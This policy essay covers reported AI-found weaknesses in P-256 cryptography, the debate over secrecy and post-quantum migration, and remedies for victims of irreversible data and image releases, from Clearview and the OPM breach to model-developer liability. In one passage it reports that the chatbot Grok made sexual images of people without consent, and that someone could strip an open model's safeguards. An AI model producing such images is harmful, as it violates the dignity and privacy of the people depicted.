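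On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement doesn't mention a pause. Two days later, the NSA was still weighing limits on such research, according to a Reuters report cited in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026).

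### The case against slowing the research

The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) wants companies to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If they stop trying, any weaknesses remain and fewer defenders know about them. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

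The best reply is the officials' worry about theft. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Doing so would give spies something very valuable to steal, and defenders already know enough to start migrating. This is a decent argument against finishing an attack, but a weaker one against looking for weaknesses, since other developers are only months behind and may not warn anyone.

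The NSA's reported request would have let a small team continue, leaving fewer people who could leak a result but also fewer who could check it. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that some attacks are easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check, and often needs human experts even if a computer has verified the proof. A team chosen by the NSA might not include the right experts.

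### Which systems are affected?

The government hasn't said which encryption methods are weak. The best-known attempt to infer them is *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for several methods, including elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, but still allowed larger curves and RSA for now. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. One of these curves, P-256, protects a large part of the web.

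Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required the larger curve and long RSA keys. Its new list might therefore look the same whether or not anyone had found an attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends only one method of each kind, so it may leave out a good one.

There are other hints. Google says its Chrome browser will stop accepting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites' identities, but has not said why (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. Valsorda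 is probably right about the 256-bit curves, though the hints may all come from the same few briefings. There is much less evidence that RSA is affected.

Schneier points out that cryptographers call a method "broken" when any attack on it takes clearly less work than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry the attack out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster, but a billion computers each doing a billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. Nobody has published the true number of steps, so outsiders can't tell whether the weakness is closer to this example or to something a government could use now.

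### Are the new methods sound?

The standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and as far as anyone has said publicly, they are still secure. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found don't affect these standards.

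Some of the alarm came from a separate paper that Anthropic published on 30 November. It reports AI-found results on lattices, including a theoretical attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. According to Goldwasser, the attack would need a quantum computer and resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems, and the work doesn't improve any known attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream methods. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Valsorda finds the results mildly reassuring, since they suggest that the companies have been attacking the new methods and that this is the best they could do.

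That confidence could still be misplaced. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson that every round of its evaluation so far had eliminated at least one candidate because of newly discovered flaws. But it is much better to find these flaws before everyone has switched. Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is now choosing new ones.

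A system can also combine both generations of encryption in a hybrid scheme. Two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the message. If the chance of a break within ten years were 50% for the curve and 5% for ML-KEM, and the two were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 2.5%. They aren't fully independent, because the same AI could attack both, but adding the old method takes little extra computation. Google recommends this arrangement to website operators.

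### How far has migration got?

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline under the NSA's rules for national security systems |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome starts showing a full-page warning on sites that still depend on the rejected P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish migrating their own systems, which they had planned to do several years from now |
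| 2030 | US federal agencies finish migrating (previously 2035) |

Otto (2026) reports the January deadline in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. NIST plans to bring forward the dates for retiring the older methods. Johnson reports that Google and Cloudflare had already set targets similar to or earlier than the government's.

Web browsing is further along than these dates suggest. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the traffic people sent to its network used post-quantum key agreement. Most of those people did nothing, because browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on for them. But the figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare, not the one from Cloudflare to the website's own server, or from a hospital to its laboratory.

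A forged signature can't reveal an old message, so engineers had treated replacing signature methods as less urgent than replacing encryption. Valsorda now considers both urgent, but would still start with encryption. The hardest cases are devices that use a built-in method to check whether an update is genuine. The NSA warns that this method may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and that some equipment will need replacing. These devices therefore need to be protected before someone buys them, and a purchasing rule adopted now can prevent replacements later.

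Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He compares it to fixing the year 2000 bug without the years of planning and testing. A failed upgrade that takes down a hospital's computers for a day may do more harm than an eavesdropper would have. The hospital therefore has reason to start with long-lived secrets and test each change, but it can begin listing its systems at once.

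### What should stay secret?

Withholding an attack protects systems that haven't migrated. It also delays the reading of recorded messages, and some of their secrets go out of date in the meantime. In Mosca's inequality, delaying the break by a year protects one more year's worth of records, the same as finishing migration a year earlier.

An announcement helps if it speeds up migration by more than it speeds up a rival. Suppose that if the government says nothing, migration takes five years and the rival finds the attack in six. An announcement cuts migration to three years, but it also encourages the rival, who succeeds in five. If records must stay secret for ten years, the loss falls from 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 years' worth of records to 10 + 3 − 5 = 8.

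By this test, publishing the attack itself now would probably be a mistake. Owners don't need the method to migrate, but a rival could use it immediately. Replacing encryption in billions of devices would take far longer than the 90 days software maintainers usually get to fix a flaw, or even the ten months that the DNA screening repair took.

Whether to name the affected methods without explaining the attack is a harder decision. Naming them would show rivals where to look, but Valsorda's analysis and Google's announcement have already done much of that. It would also let owners of P-256 systems act first and spare others some of the panic Soghoian describes. The case for still withholding the names therefore looks weak, unless the guesses about P-256 are wrong.

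Keeping a weakness secret also doesn't protect people from those who know about it. The NSA defends American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and the companies told the US government first. Soghoian adds that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A journalist outside the US therefore has good reason to want the weakness kept secret only briefly and the encryption replaced quickly.

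### How soon would someone else find it?

Cryptography has a few well-documented cases in which people working in the open rediscovered a secret result:

| Result | Found in secret | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method now called RSA | 1973, at the British agency GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman, a way of agreeing on a key | 1974, at GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | 1974, at IBM | 1990 | 16 years |

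If the 2026 findings stayed secret for 16 years, a migration that ends in 2030 would finish long before they became public, but if they stayed secret for only two years, they would become public in 2028, with two years of migration left. Three cases are too few for an average, and the sample is biased because a result that nobody ever rediscovered may still be secret and so missing from it.

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the new findings belong on this list. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended methods in 2015, which Wang takes as a sign that it already knew of a weakness. If so, the secret lasted at least 11 years. But the agency may have just wanted a larger safety margin, and only people with access to classified information could say which explanation is right.

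All these gaps come from a time when people had to do the mathematics themselves. The most relevant recent evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have similar models, separately found weaknesses within months of each other. The companies don't say in their statement whether they found the same one, and they are keeping the dates secret, so nobody outside can measure the gap. If it was the same one, a third company could find it soon. The companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

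Theft could end the secrecy even sooner, because a developer that steals the findings doesn't need a model good enough to make them. The time left for migration therefore also depends on how well Anthropic and OpenAI guard their files.

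## What is owed to those already exposed?

When a clinic replaces weak encryption, it protects patients whose test results it hasn't sent yet, but not those whose results an eavesdropper has already recorded. Most measures taken after an irreversible release likewise prevent future harm but do nothing for people already harmed.

### Preventing harm or repairing it

The case for accepting this gap is that money spent on prevention goes further. Suppose a city has $1 million to spend on identity theft. It can pay $2,000 each to 500 people who have lost that much, or fund a measure that saves 1,000 others from losing $2,000. Compensation moves $1 million of losses from victims to taxpayers, whereas prevention avoids $2 million of losses altogether. If the city asked its residents before anyone knew whom the thieves would rob, most would probably choose prevention. (The comparison undercounts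 compensation a little, because $2,000 matters more to someone who has just lost it.)

The opposing argument depends on who caused the harm. A driver who hits a cyclist still owes her something after donating to road safety, even if the donation prevents several other accidents. Similarly, a company that uses a woman's face without asking owes something to her in particular. Critics reply that people sympathize more with a victim they can name than with an equally real person who will be harmed next year, and that policy shouldn't follow this bias. But the driver would owe the cyclist just as much if nobody felt sorry for her.

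The two arguments conflict only when the money comes from one budget. If the releaser compensates its victims, the city can still spend its $1 million on prevention. A rich defendant could afford this. For instance, an Illinois lawsuit over face scans could cost Apple tens of billions of dollars (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). But a releaser may be anonymous, bankrupt or out of legal reach, and when a government loses its own employees' records, taxpayers pay for both compensation and prevention.

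### A stake in Clearview

Clearview AI, the face search company, has very little money relative to the number of people whose photos it has scraped. According to Hamilton, the mediator in a group of American lawsuits against Clearview said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore agreed that the claimants would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake if Clearview was sold or went public. Failing that, a court-appointed official could sell their claim to an investor, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court approved the deal.

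The stake was worth $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of the company at about $225 million. If 200 million Americans are in the database and all claimed, they would get an average of 26 cents each, before lawyers' fees. If only 1% claimed, they would get an average of $26. Illinois law allows at least $1,000 per violation, but $1,000 for each of ten million residents would total $10 billion, over 40 times what the company was worth.

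The deal also tied the payout to Clearview's success, so people already in the database would have gained from a business that grows by adding others. Hamilton quotes a law review's complaint about "transforming victims into shareholders". Biometric Update reports that some claimants said they would rather bankrupt the company. Bankruptcy might have ended the scraping, but other creditors would have been paid first, and a buyer could have acquired the photos.

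All eight of the claimants' original representatives refused the deal, and the lead lawyers found four new ones. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia backed an appeal against it. They argued that Clearview should at least have to let everyone in the country opt out, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports.

In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody had negotiated solely for those who would get one. The court did think that a stake could be a fair payment and that the deal didn't have to limit Clearview's business, since the claims were weak and the company had little cash. No new deal seems to have followed, so more than six years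 after the first lawsuits the claimants have received nothing.

Hamilton mentions a similar conflict in asbestos cases, between people who are already ill and people who have only breathed in the dust. The first group wants generous payments now, and the second wants money kept for later. People a scraper hasn't reached are in a weaker position than either group, because they have no claim yet and nobody represents them at the negotiations.

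### Credit monitoring for stolen fingerprints

The US government spent much more on victims after hackers, whom most assessments linked to China, broke into its Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The two thefts, disclosed in 2015, affected about 22.1 million people. That September, OPM raised its estimate of the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million (OPM 2015).

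OPM offered the victims three years of credit and identity monitoring, which Congress extended to ten years, with $5 million of insurance per person. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Data Breaches* (2019) that the agency had committed about $421 million by November 2018. About 3 million people had used the services, and the insurer had paid 61 claims averaging $1,800, about $110,000 in total.

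The package included more than insurance, but GAO found no study showing that people with such services suffered less identity theft, or noticed fraud sooner, than people who checked their own accounts for free. An earlier GAO report found that companies often offer monitoring after a breach to avoid liability or comply with state law.

The small number of claims may also mean that the thieves weren't interested in fraud. A spy agency would have better uses for the records. An American intelligence officer working under a false name could be identified at a foreign border that scans fingerprints, and credit monitoring would not help her. The services listed in OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* all deal with credit and identity theft.

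OPM said in 2015 that there was little anyone could do with the fingerprints, but that this could change as technology advanced. Biometric Update reported at the time that OPM had promised to tell the victims if new ways to misuse the fingerprints appeared. The promise is modest, but future misuse is the right danger to address.

The monitoring was due to end by 30 September 2026. OPM considered extending it but decided the programme was too expensive for so few claims, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). In August, members of Congress Mark Warner and Eleanor Holmes Norton proposed lifetime protection, though similar bills had failed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life*, explains that stolen records can become more valuable, since someone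 who was a junior employee in 2015 may now have a sensitive job. This is a good argument that the duty to victims is a lasting one, but it doesn't show that credit monitoring is the way to fulfil it.

A lawsuit did little better. The government made $63 million available in 2022 for people who could show that the theft had caused them financial hardship. It paid $4.8 million to just over 5,000 of them, about $950 each, and the remaining $58.2 million went back to the Treasury. People with documented expenses can meet a requirement to prove loss, but the intelligence officer can't, and neither, probably, can many fraud victims who don't know which of several leaks exposed their details.

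### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images published without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces both duties, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Taking a picture down doesn't delete copies on private disks, but it can still prevent much of the harm, because each new viewer adds to the harm. If 1,000 people have seen a picture and 9,000 more would come across it, removal prevents up to 90% of the viewings. A researcher writing for Techdirt (2026) found that victims fear the pictures will appear whenever someone looks them up, and that they could lose a job or a relationship as a result. She adds that victims have to file removal requests themselves, and that AI can produce new pictures faster than they can report them.

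Some evidence suggests that a legal duty makes platforms act. Before the deadline, researchers found that the social network X removed AI-made nudes far more quickly when they reported them under copyright law than under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity, according to Hindi (2026). Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that all the major platforms have since set up a way to request removal, but that victims' advocates expect it will take lawsuits to make them comply fully.

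Enforcement against platforms has so far consisted mainly of warnings. The FTC wrote to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools and apparently had no removal process. In September, it was still asking victims to report unresponsive platforms (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It doesn't seem to have announced a case against any platform or said how many complaints it has received.

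The Act's criminal provisions took effect a year earlier and have produced more results. In April James Strahler, who had over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, became the first person convicted under them, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the campaign group NCOSE. The group also reports that the government seized two websites that distributed fake sexual images. Strahler received 15 years in prison in September. His crimes also included real sexual images and threats of violence (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*), so his sentence gives little indication of what a court would give for fake images alone. NCOSE supports a bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims sue the people who distribute such images.

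### Does a future-only rule reward early movers?

A ban on new scraping would leave Clearview with its 70 billion photos and fewer rivals, which might let it charge more for searches. Companies that expect such a ban have a reason to collect as much as they can before it starts.

But dropping the ban would make the companies equal by letting all of them scrape, which would expose people who aren't yet in any database. It would be better to keep the ban and add rules on what the early company does next. Legislators are rightly reluctant to punish a company for scraping that was legal at the time, but each new search or sale is a new act that they can restrict or tax. They can also discourage a last-minute rush to scrape by making the ban apply from the day they announce it.

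### "The harm is already done"

A company could also exploit the focus on future harm by arguing that, because its release can't be undone, there is no point in pursuing the company.

Compensation is for past harm. Remaining protective value leaves out past harm, so it doesn't help a court decide what the releaser owes, though it does help a government decide what to do next. A company that says nobody is left to protect should have to prove it, because that claim is often false. Clearview, for example, has grown since its first European fine.

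### Who pays for the defence?

Hospitals buy backups, volunteers repair open-source software and governments test DNA screeners, while the developers whose releases make this work more urgent keep their revenue. A policy that relies more on protecting potential victims shifts more of the work and expense to the public.

The best argument for public funding is that much of this spending is worthwhile anyway. Offline backups help after a fire as well as after a break-in, and a hospital shouldn't have to wait for them until a court makes a developer pay. This justifies spending public money first, but it isn't a reason against recovering some of it from the developer later.

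### Liability, insurance and levies

Making releasers liable for the damage would answer all three objections if victims can identify whom to sue. They usually can when the model is closed. People are suing xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made without consent, and in July xAI sued one of its own users over such material, according to Techdirt. But when a model's weights are published, a woman may never learn which model someone used to make such a picture of her, or who removed its safeguards.

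American courts have faced a similar problem. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES to claim damages from its manufacturers according to their market shares, even though she couldn't tell which company had made the pills. Courts could divide damages among the developers of image models by download counts, but a careful developer with a popular model might then pay more than a careless one with few users.

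The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software but exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption should protect hobbyists, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model.

Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. A developer worth $225 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2.25 million, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have the money.

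Compulsory insurance would deal with the same problem before the release. To publish the model, the developer would need $1 billion of cover, which should cost at least $10 million, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the model first. But insurers have almost no record of past losses. One model could cause claims all over the world at the same time, and because nobody can recall the weights, the risk has no end date. Many insurers would probably refuse, which in practice would ban the release. A government could limit the requirement to the most capable models so that universities could still publish small ones.

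A levy on developers avoids the need to trace each injury to a model. Since 1988 the United States has taxed vaccines, at 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, to compensate people injured by vaccines without making them prove that a manufacturer was at fault. A 1% levy on a $300 million training run would raise $3 million, which could help victims directly or employ 15 engineers for a year, at $200,000 each, to repair open-source software. A flat levy doesn't reward caution, so developers that publish weights might have to pay a higher rate than those that can still withdraw a model. Collecting the levy from foreign developers would be difficult, as European regulators have found with their fines against Clearview.

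Victims in a large group may still get no money individually. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's use of location data. The money goes to lawyers and outside organisations, and none goes to the people affected, because paying all of them would be "infeasible" (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*). If the organisations spend the money well, it could protect people in future, but it doesn't repay those whose data Google used.

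### Measures that help both groups

| Measure | People already exposed | People not yet exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on private face searches | Shops can't look them up | The same protection if someone scrapes them later |
| Closing nudifier services | Fewer new pictures of them, though the old ones remain | Fewer first pictures |
| Identity checks that don't rely on a stolen number | The stolen number becomes less useful | A later theft does less harm |
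| Offline backups at a hospital | A second break-in does less damage | A first break-in does less damage |

GAO's experts recommended the third of these. They also recommended credit freezes, which stop a thief from opening an account in someone else's name and have been free in the US since 2018. Both measures would probably have helped the OPM victims more than insurance that hardly anyone claimed, though neither would protect the intelligence officer.

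Even these measures can conflict with compensation. The ACLU's 2022 settlement closed off Clearview's private market, which "significantly impacted the relief possible" for the other claimants, according to a court filing quoted by Biometric Update. Many of them would presumably still prefer the ban on private searches to 26 cents in compensation.
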